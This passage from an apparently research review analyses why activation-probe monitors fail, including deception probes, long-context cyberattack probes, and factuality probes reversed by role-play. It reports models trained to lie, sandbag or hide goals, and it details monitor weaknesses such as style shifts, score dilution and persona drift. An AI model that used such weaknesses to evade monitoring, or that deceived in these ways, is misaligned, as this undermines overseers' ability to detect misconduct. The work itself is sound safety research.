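About half of the Apollo probe's loss therefore looks like a threshold failure. The did-you-lie probe is already close to its best possible performance, so its loss is almost entirely a ranking failure. The Apollo probe ranks the trained lies about as well as the did-you-lie probe does, but an operator who saw only the balanced accuracies would think it had lost nearly all its signal.

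Cooney and colleagues also retrained both probes on each organism's own activations. The probes' training examples therefore passed through the same altered weights, so a general shift in activations caused by fine-tuning can't explain the failures. These lies must differ in some way from the lies in the training set. The Apollo probe's AUROC of only 0.68 on their control with a prompted gender secret supports the same conclusion. Cooney and colleagues did not report probes trained on the organisms' own lies, so it is unclear how much better a linear probe could have done.

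The judge scored 0.82 on the same organisms, but partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the belief, and then let the judge read that reasoning. This excluded any organism that lied without revealing it in its reasoning, although a monitor that can catch such a model would be especially valuable. The judge's scores on the trivia test also suggest that it relies heavily on the reasoning trace. It scored 0.95 or more on most of the reasoning models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which write no separate trace.

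This bias is hard to avoid because researchers can label a reply as a lie only if they have evidence that the model believes something else, and any method that provides this evidence is itself a kind of lie detector. The test set therefore contains only lies that at least one method can already detect.

### Many ways to separate the same examples

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers six scenarios and includes both prompted and trained lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the labelling rule for instructed lies, which requires that the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement it otherwise gets right. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings.

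Natarajan and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe for the small model Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, including some from Liars' Bench. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Training the probe on instructions about lying under pressure raised its score on the MASK dataset to 0.697.

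Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993, so the activations contained enough information to separate the labels on nearly every dataset, and the general probe was using the wrong direction. But the separate probes may have learned quirks of their datasets, such as the wording of the prompts that produced the lies, so a real deception detector might not reach 0.993 even with ideal training data.

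In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but a general probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classifies it correctly. They suggest that the general probe may count an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

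Boxo and colleagues found that many directions can separate honest from deceptive examples. They had models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

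The number of distinct signals is probably smaller, because each estimated direction is slightly off and removing it leaves some of the same signal for the next round. Even so, many different choices of w work on the training data. Some may track deception itself, while others track a tone or vocabulary that happens to accompany it in that dataset. Only some of these directions will work on other data.

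Yoo and Skapars searched the 100 main directions, or principal components, of their role-play data for those that also work on other kinds of deception. They refitted the probe on various subsets of these components, each time using only role-play data. Besides the sandbagging test, they used two tests of concealed insider trading, on which the full role-play probe scored 0.706 and 0.874.

The role-play probe did no better when it used only the components it weighted most heavily than when it used all of them, so the features it relied on most were mainly the ones that didn't transfer. A probe with weights learned from role-play scored below chance on sandbagging when it used only the components that mattered most to a probe trained on sandbagging. A component can evidently be useful in both settings but need different weights in each.

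The search that found the best subset needed labelled examples from the new test, which an operator facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. A language model chose components without those labels, by reading the role-play examples at the two ends of each component and rating how general the contrast seemed. This helped much less on sandbagging than on the harder insider-trading test. These results come from one layer of one small model, but they show that the same training data can produce much better or worse probes.

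### When more varied training data helps

A change in writing style alone can make a deception probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Kumar then tested eight style variants, which Paper Notes' summary of the paper (2026) says included pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and formal academic prose. The summary gives an average AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also cites Kumar's finding that style alone reduced probes on the largest model to chance.

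Larger models thus seemed to make probes more fragile, but this effect disappeared when Kumar added some of the styles to the training data. On styles that were still new to the probes, average AUROC rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. The activations contained features that stayed stable across styles, but the original training set had let the probes rely on features that changed with style.

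Kumar also found that the probes do not merely measure the model's uncertainty about its next word, which could rise when it lies. Probe scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with this uncertainty, and removing its effect lowered AUROC by no more than 0.004. Restricting the probe to a single principal component gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more components recovered most of the signal. This fits Boxo and colleagues' finding that the signal is spread over many directions.

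But more varied training data doesn't always help. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, and median balanced accuracy on the trivia lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. It's hard to draw a general lesson from these results, except that a developer can't assume more varied data will improve the probe for a particular model.

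The Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison, although it didn't use activation probes. It fine-tuned language models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights throughout the model. Such a detector can learn far more complicated rules than a linear probe.

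They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, deliberate underperformance, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. The lies were on-policy, meaning the models produced them themselves. For the main test, they trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. AUROC on the types in the training set rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

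Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on models that underperformed at chess, since both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Training on several types of lie didn't improve results on types left out of training, and most of the improvement on the types included came within the first 400 examples.

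A much more flexible detector failed in a similar way, which makes it less likely that probes fail on new kinds of deception just because they are linear. The activations could still contain a general signal, because Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors to give a one-word answer, and a model may not be able to report everything its activations contain. Larger models were also much better without training, with Qwen3-235B reaching an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 from prompting alone.

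The contrast with Kumar's result suggests that it matters what varies in the training data. Kumar varied a feature unrelated to the label and tested the probe on the same kind of lie in a new style. Hopkins and colleagues varied the kind of lie and tested on further kinds. Variety may stop a detector from relying on style without teaching it what different lies have in common. This explanation is tentative, since Hollinsworth and colleagues, with a much broader training set, detected denials of hidden goals at a median AUROC of about 0.9.

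### Whether the test lies are lies

All of these figures depend on the labels being right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo study.

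Part of their objection is that a model can mislead people without intending to. They consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably just producing a learned response, without trying to influence what Alice believes. A detector of deceptive intent arguably shouldn't flag these answers, but a test that labels every wrong answer as deception would count each unflagged answer as an error.

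Role-play similarly makes it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller-style scene that described its rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed AI researchers, which it seldom did for a control set of real system prompts. The model may be like an actor on stage, who says false things without deceiving the audience.

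Prompts can also change what a model believes, or at least what it consistently acts on. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. Its claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says in other contexts but may be sincere in that conversation.

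Another example comes from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, which the benchmark's developers have since revised. A user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon and asks for one letter only. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to frustrate the user's plan, which makes the response an unusual example of deception. Cooney and colleagues also found problems with the published labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, an automated check flagged the supposedly correct answer as questionable in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The researchers don't know how much this affects the published results.

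The objection weakens the evidence from both successful and failed tests. The high AUROC on the insider-trading test may show only that the Apollo probe detects a model playing a dishonest trader. The improvement with model capability on the trivia test may partly reflect better detection of instructions to lie. Some of the low scores on MASK may arise because the probes correctly do not classify role-play as lying. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second check by GPT-5. They list reflexive answers and changed beliefs among the possible reasons their detectors failed to transfer.

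Doubts about what the labels mean are less of a problem for other results. Kumar's probes separated the two classes almost perfectly until the style changed, and did so again after training on more styles. The doubts apply equally at each stage, so they can't easily explain the collapse or the recovery. The threshold correction doesn't depend on the meaning of the labels either. There is better evidence of belief for the organisms built by Cooney and colleagues than for most, but it comes mainly from the reasoning trace. Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on reasoning can't show whether a detector works on deception that the model never puts into words.

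Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that probes will fail. Developers may also misjudge what kind of probe they have built. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and noted that several presented as deception probes were in effect trained to detect lies. Such a probe could miss a model that deceives by leaving something out.

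### A probe that transferred well

The best evidence that narrow training doesn't always make a probe fail on new kinds of data comes from probes that detect something other than deception. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all the synthetic training data in a range of tones, lengths, languages and styles. The probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

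McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, similar to medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the computation. The test data differed in distribution from the training data, since most of it came from people or actual clinical records.

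These probes probably transferred better than deception probes because the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in the text, and the label doesn't depend on what the model secretly believes. The training data may also have helped. It varied in many ways unrelated to the label, and McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words. Their result, like Kumar's, is consistent with the idea that a probe does better when its training data make superficial cues unreliable.

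The test was also easier than deployment would be, because McKenzie and colleagues discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. They used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels, which reduces this concern.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. That is too weak for the probe to serve as an alarm by itself, but it could pass suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute. Some superficial cues also still affected the probe's scores. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit because of the word "emergency", and it scored a request for help with harassing people lower when that request came after one for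 a Barcelona itinerary.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probes' performance. With more examples, they overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest monitor that had no such training. This may be the study's most useful result for an operator, but it requires labelled examples of the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Verified examples of a model deliberately deceiving its operators during a long task are much rarer than high-stakes conversations, which a hospital chatbot produces every day. Researchers also disagree about how to label even short examples of deception.

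### A baseline for tests of long inference

None of these failures required long inference. The Apollo probe skips the reasoning trace, the did-you-lie probe reads a single answer token, and most of the test replies are short. AUROC still fell by 0.16 when the Apollo probe moved from prompted to trained lies, and by about 0.5 on the largest model when Kumar changed the writing style. A similar fall in a long agent run is therefore weak evidence that length or unusual computation is the cause, because such runs nearly always differ from the training data in style and kind of misconduct too.

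The remedy depends on which of these differences matters. If long reasoning mostly changes vocabulary and style, adding some long examples to the training set might restore the probe, as adding examples did for Kumar's new styles. If it leads to a new kind of misconduct, the results of Hopkins and colleagues suggest that even a varied set of long examples might not be enough.

A control with short inputs can help separate the effect of a new kind of deception from the effect of length. Suppose a probe trained on one-line lies has an AUROC of 0.75 on 50-step agent runs in which the model hides its mistakes. The researcher could test the same probe on one-paragraph reports that hide similar mistakes in the same style. If it also scores 0.75 there, the probe detects hidden mistakes poorly, and there is no sign that length made it worse. If it scores 0.95 on the short reports, something about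 the long runs lowers the score, which could be dilution over many tokens, harder tasks, worse labels or unusual activations.

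## Tests on very long inputs and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to testing the effect of length by itself. They took cyberattack probes trained on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on the same kind of misconduct in prompts that nearly filled the model's limit of about a million tokens. The labels depend on what the user asks for, not on what the model believes, so most of the doubts about labels in deception tests don't apply.

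The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless short prompts and 41 conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns. To build harmless long prompts, Kramár and colleagues took coding requests from real traffic, had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, and put the recalled code before or after the request. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They left out long attacks that shared a request with the training data. The test included 812 harmless long prompts, and the published error rates are consistent with 231 long attacks.

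### How the Gemini probes combine token scores

The probes differ mainly in how they combine up to a million activations into one score. The mean linear probe computes w·x for every token and averages the results. The more elaborate designs first pass each token's activation through a small neural network that outputs a shorter vector y.

An attention probe has several heads, ten by default, and each head h has two learned vectors. The product v·y is the token's score, and exp(q·y) is the weight that score gets. The probe takes the weighted average over all n tokens and adds up the heads:

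f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ].

The hard-maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, drops the weights and takes the single highest score for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

The rolling-window probe applies the attention weights within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A similar, older design takes the highest value of a running average of a linear probe's scores. Each new average is half the current token's score and half the previous average.

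For example, suppose every token in a harmless program scores −1 except one that scores 6, while an attack contains ten tokens in a row that score 4. A hard maximum gives the program 6 and the attack 4, so the harmless program scores higher. The running average gives the program 2.5 and the attack almost 4. A plain ten-token average gives them −0.3 and 4, which almost removes the effect of the single high-scoring token. Extra heads can make a hard maximum worse, because each head adds its own highest token score to the total.

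Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at hard-maximum designs. The score it optimised included some long prompts, so its results on long prompts don't cleanly test transfer from short ones.

### Errors on prompts of nearly a million tokens

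For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on short validation prompts. They also set the threshold on short prompts. The last three rows of the table are text monitors, Gemini models prompted to classify the input.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged |
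|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Attention, hard maximum at test time only | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 1.88% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
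| Rolling window, hard maximum at test time only | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 0.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 0.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 0.2% |

The mean linear probe and the attention probe worked reasonably well on short prompts but almost completely failed on long ones. The 20-head hard-maximum probe caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments, missed 7 of 231 long attacks and flagged 10 of 812 harmless long prompts. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 6%, but that range is tiny compared with the gap between miss rates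 of 3% and 88%.

These error rates use a fixed threshold, so they don't cleanly separate threshold failures from ranking failures. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts, so an operator could have lowered its threshold at least a little without flagging any of them. Some of its failure was therefore probably a threshold failure. The mean linear probe looks worse because it flagged attacks and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate (2 of 231 and 4 of 812), though these counts are too small to support a strong conclusion.

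Most of this would not show in a single summary number. Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by the same weighted error that they use to set thresholds. The attention probe scores 3.53% on that measure, against 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A reader with only those figures would conclude that the attention probe was slightly worse than the best design and slightly better than a small language model.

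Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed over half the long attacks but only 11.37% of the short ones. It reads text without using a probe, so long inputs can make a monitor fail for reasons unrelated to activations. The larger Gemini models did much better.

### What the repair implies about the cause

The two rows that use attention training are the most informative. Both probes learned from short prompts in the same way, and their designs differ only in how they pool scores at test time. The probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks with the weighted average and none with the hard maximum. So the tokens of the harmful request still produced high scores, but averaging them with hundreds of thousands of others diluted them, as expected from the arithmetic. If long inputs had changed the activations so much that weights learned from short prompts no longer worked, changing the pooling rule would have helped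 little.

That comparison isn't enough on its own, because a monitor that flags 44% of harmless prompts might be responding to unusual activations throughout them. The rolling-window probe is better evidence because it kept false alarms low. Its false alarm rate on short harmless prompts was 0.7%. If those prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and every 1,000 tokens carried an independent 0.7% chance of a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt would trigger one 99.8% of the time. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, so that the 0.7% applied to every 10,000, the figure would still be 47%. The actual rate was 1.23%, so nearly all of the added code must have scored safely below the threshold, including code hundreds of thousands of tokens into the prompt.

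The 20-head hard-maximum probe had a false-alarm rate of 1.12% on short prompts. Under the same assumptions, greater length would raise that to between 64% and nearly 100%, and the observed rate on long inputs was 82.14%. Length could therefore also account for the whole increase here, leaving no excess to attribute to unusual activations, though this doesn't prove that length is the only cause.

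An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the harmless prompts, so the design could handle long inputs when trained on them. This training took 22 times the resources, largely because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling window got most of the benefit from short data alone. It had no advantage on ordinary short classification tasks with a different model, Gemma 2 9B, where its median AUROC was 0.979, against 0.983 for plain attention. The window seems to help only with long inputs.

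So the near-total failure on long inputs came mostly from aggregation. The activations may still have drifted somewhat. Kramár and colleagues don't compare a request's score on its own with its score after 900,000 tokens of code, and a pooling rule that needs only one high-scoring window would tolerate moderate drift. The inputs were also mild in one respect, since long stretches of public code are ordinary text and Gemini only read them. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and name the monitoring of outputs as future work.

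Changes in content degraded the repaired probe's performance more than length did. The next table shows the errors on conversations where the attack emerges gradually, attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Classifier | Gradual attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
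| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 20.85% | 9.84% | 7.61% | 38.52% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.41% | 14.75% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

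The rolling-window probe missed 3% of attacks buried in nearly a million tokens, 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks disguised as stories. Training on long prompts didn't help much with the last two kinds of attack. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the test sets use different requests, but the choice of requests is unlikely to explain differences this large.

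A ten-token window might miss a gradual attack because no ten-token span contains the whole attack. Each activation carries information from earlier in the conversation, so a probe could in principle detect intent that builds up over several turns. The probe would have to learn this from examples, and it had 41 to train on.

### Conversations that reverse a factuality direction

A conversation can also change what an individual activation's score means, and no pooling rule helps with that. Lampinen and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They fitted a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the answer token, whether the answer was factual. This measures how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have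 given.

They summarise the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ_i [ φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻) ].

Suppose that for "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" the answer "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowered both scores by 4, the question would still add 5, because equal shifts cancel out. If "No" fell to −1 and "Yes" rose to 2, the question would add −3. A negative margin therefore points to a ranking failure, with wrong answers scoring above correct ones. Lampinen and colleagues saw a general lowering of scores after one of their conversations, in addition to the reversal.

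The probe that reversed on "opposite day" was fitted without any preceding conversation, and it may have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give all along, rather than the factual one. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so the two nearly always coincide, and a probe can easily learn to detect the former. Gemma's accuracy on the general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day, so the answer it was supposed to give had changed.

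Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, so that the probe would learn a direction that separates true from false answers whether or not the model is playing opposite day. This more robust probe still failed in the longer conversations. The margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, but not for general science questions, after the conversation about consciousness and after another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

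The model's answers changed in the same way. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions. Accuracy on general questions was 95.0% after either conversation. The consciousness questions are a poor test by themselves because the "factual" answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed. The chakra conversation was partly meant to avoid that problem.

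The stability of the general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it classified held-out general questions after these same conversations. That choice favored layers where the general facts stayed stable. The reversal doesn't depend on the choice of layer, since it appeared in roughly every layer where a probe could read factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model.

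Other methods did worse. Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes-or-no questions. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general questions well without a preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of the directions from those runs did worse than chance even on the general questions.

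In the main tests, the researchers replayed a script as if Gemma had produced it. When they instead gave Gemma only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, the margin reversed in much the same way. This is modest evidence that text a model writes itself does not disrupt a probe much more than scripted text the model is made to treat as its own.

The reversals also appeared and disappeared quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched roles. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This reversed much of the drop in the margin for chakra questions but did not make it positive. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin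 for general questions, while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

Stories had a much weaker effect. Gemma's activations hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. The effect seems to depend on whether the model has been speaking as someone who holds the view, not just on whether the view appears in the text.

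The reversal was weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because that model makes less use of context. The study covers only a few conversations, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

### Is the reversal an error?

Whether the probe failed in the chakra conversation depends on what its operator wanted it to detect. It failed badly as a detector of false statements, because it scored the model's false claims as the factual ones. It is less clear whether it failed as a detector of deliberate deception. Smith and colleagues suggest that a role-playing model is like an actor on stage, and if so, a probe arguably should not flag what the model says in its role.

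Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play interpretation, in which the direction tracks what is true according to the character the model is currently playing. Readings along the direction reverse every time the speaker changes and largely recover when the model is asked to criticise itself, which isn't much like how a belief behaves.

Under either interpretation, the probe is of little use to an operator when the model is in that state. A truth probe is useful mainly when the model's activations don't match its words, and after these conversations they matched. A text monitor with some physiology knowledge built in would have caught the chakra claims.

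Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41–89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3–6% without it, and truth-probe readings moved in the same direction.

Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. If the model used those directions to decide its answer, removing them should have undone most of the effect. Even a probe at the position where the model produces its answer accounted for only 1–18% of the effect, although its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers. The persona changed both the probe's reading and the answer, largely through separate mechanisms. Ghosh is less confident about this explanation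 than about the effect itself, and tested only linear probes.

A monitor can work by reading a signal that accompanies an answer without causing it. But the signal may stop accompanying the answer in a different setting, as happened in a larger study. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) assigned 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. For each persona, it compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

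Prompts changed what the models said far more than they changed the probe readings. For all 15 personas, the scores of falsehoods the persona would believe rose relative to those it would reject, but the shift was small and the believed falsehoods stayed on the false side. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers had a similarly small effect. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, it raised the believed falsehoods by 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that are true today and that the person would also have accepted scored 0.86.

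The models' behaviour supports the probe results. When Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a believed falsehood into the fine-tuned Llama's reply and then asked whether it was sure, the model stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements. It often retracted the falsehood while staying in character. A statement's probe score also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it.

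Some kinds of training moved the readings further. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In Llama, this raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false claims when challenged. Open Character Training, a more thorough way of instilling a character, raised the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.124, and the model defended 62% of them. Both methods change the weights, so these results are weak evidence about what a long conversation can do to an unaltered model. But they show that a truth probe's reading doesn't simply match what the model says.

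It is unclear why a persona moves the readings so little here when the chakra conversation reversed them. The subject matter may be one reason, since Sturgeon and colleagues used settled questions of fact. Lampinen and colleagues also found settled science stable unless the conversation was about it. Another may be that a system prompt assigns the role in advance, whereas the model in the chakra conversation appears to have argued itself into it over many replies. The position of the reading also differs. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statement in the user's turn, although scoring it in the model's own turn gave similar results. The obvious test is to run both kinds of conversation through the same probe, but nobody seems to have done this.

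Sturgeon and colleagues also found that formatting can matter more than a persona. They had trained their probe on plain sentences. When they put similar sentences into Llama's chat format, the probe still ranked true sentences above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. A developer who had picked one of those middle layers might well have blamed the persona for the failure.

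### Drift away from the assistant persona

In most long conversations, nobody assigns the model a role, so the practical question is whether it slips into one by itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when behaving normally minus its average over the roles it fully adopted. The further an activation lies along this axis, the more the model is acting as its usual self.

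Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near their normal position throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models and with all three simulated users.

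The conversations on different subjects had the same maximum length, so the number of turns can't explain the difference. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. So the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. But that message also depends on the earlier conversation, so accumulated context may still matter indirectly.

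Lu and colleagues didn't test any misconduct probes, but drift along their axis could affect one in two ways. It could cause a threshold failure if the probe's weight vector w has a component along the axis. If the model represents the misconduct itself differently in another persona, the probe's ranking may get worse too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports evidence for the second, more worrying possibility. The direction it extracted for a given trait, such as assertiveness, depended on the persona, with corresponding differences in how well the probes worked. A probe built from the default assistant persona may therefore get worse as the model drifts away from that persona.

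If a probe weakens as a model moves away from its usual assistant persona, it weakens when harmful replies may be more likely. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next, and replies were more often harmful when the first turn had moved the model further from that persona. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the choice of role mattered a lot. Qwen gave more harmful replies as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

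### A lost signal and a changed meaning

The Gemini probes and the factuality probe failed in different ways and need different repairs. In the Gemini tests, the scores for the harmful tokens were still usable, but averaging them with the other tokens' scores diluted them. This dilution grows with the number of tokens, regardless of their content, and Kramár and colleagues could fix most of the problem without labelling new prompts. In the chakra conversation, the score at a single answer token was already reversed, so a better pooling rule could not fix it, and taking the highest-scoring window would pick out the wrong statements more reliably.

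Reversing the probe's sign wouldn't help either, because the probe still scored general facts correctly at the same point in the conversation. An operator would have to know which topics had reversed. A probe trained with added opposite-day examples worked on opposite-day conversations but not on a conversation about chakras, so it isn't clear how many kinds of conversation the training set would need.

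Token count is a poor predictor of whether a probe will reverse. Three short exchanges reversed the simplest factuality probe, while the Gemini probes' scores were still good enough to catch 97% of attacks with nearly a million tokens of code. This is probably partly because of what the probes are trained to detect. Whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on who is answering, but what counts as "true" or "honest" can depend on the speaker's standpoint. Pooling should therefore be the main concern for a probe that detects cyberattack requests in a coding assistant. Activations are much more likely to change meaning for a lie detector in a companion app, where users confide in the model and ask about its inner life.

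## Probes read while a model reasons

If long inference puts a model in unusual internal states, they should appear during its reasoning trace, where each token depends on all the reasoning before it. The Apollo probe does not read activations from the reasoning trace, but other researchers have read them at many points along it. Most of their probes predict something that software can check, such as what the final answer will be or whether it will be correct or harmful, and few are meant to detect deception.

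### Which traces last long enough to measure

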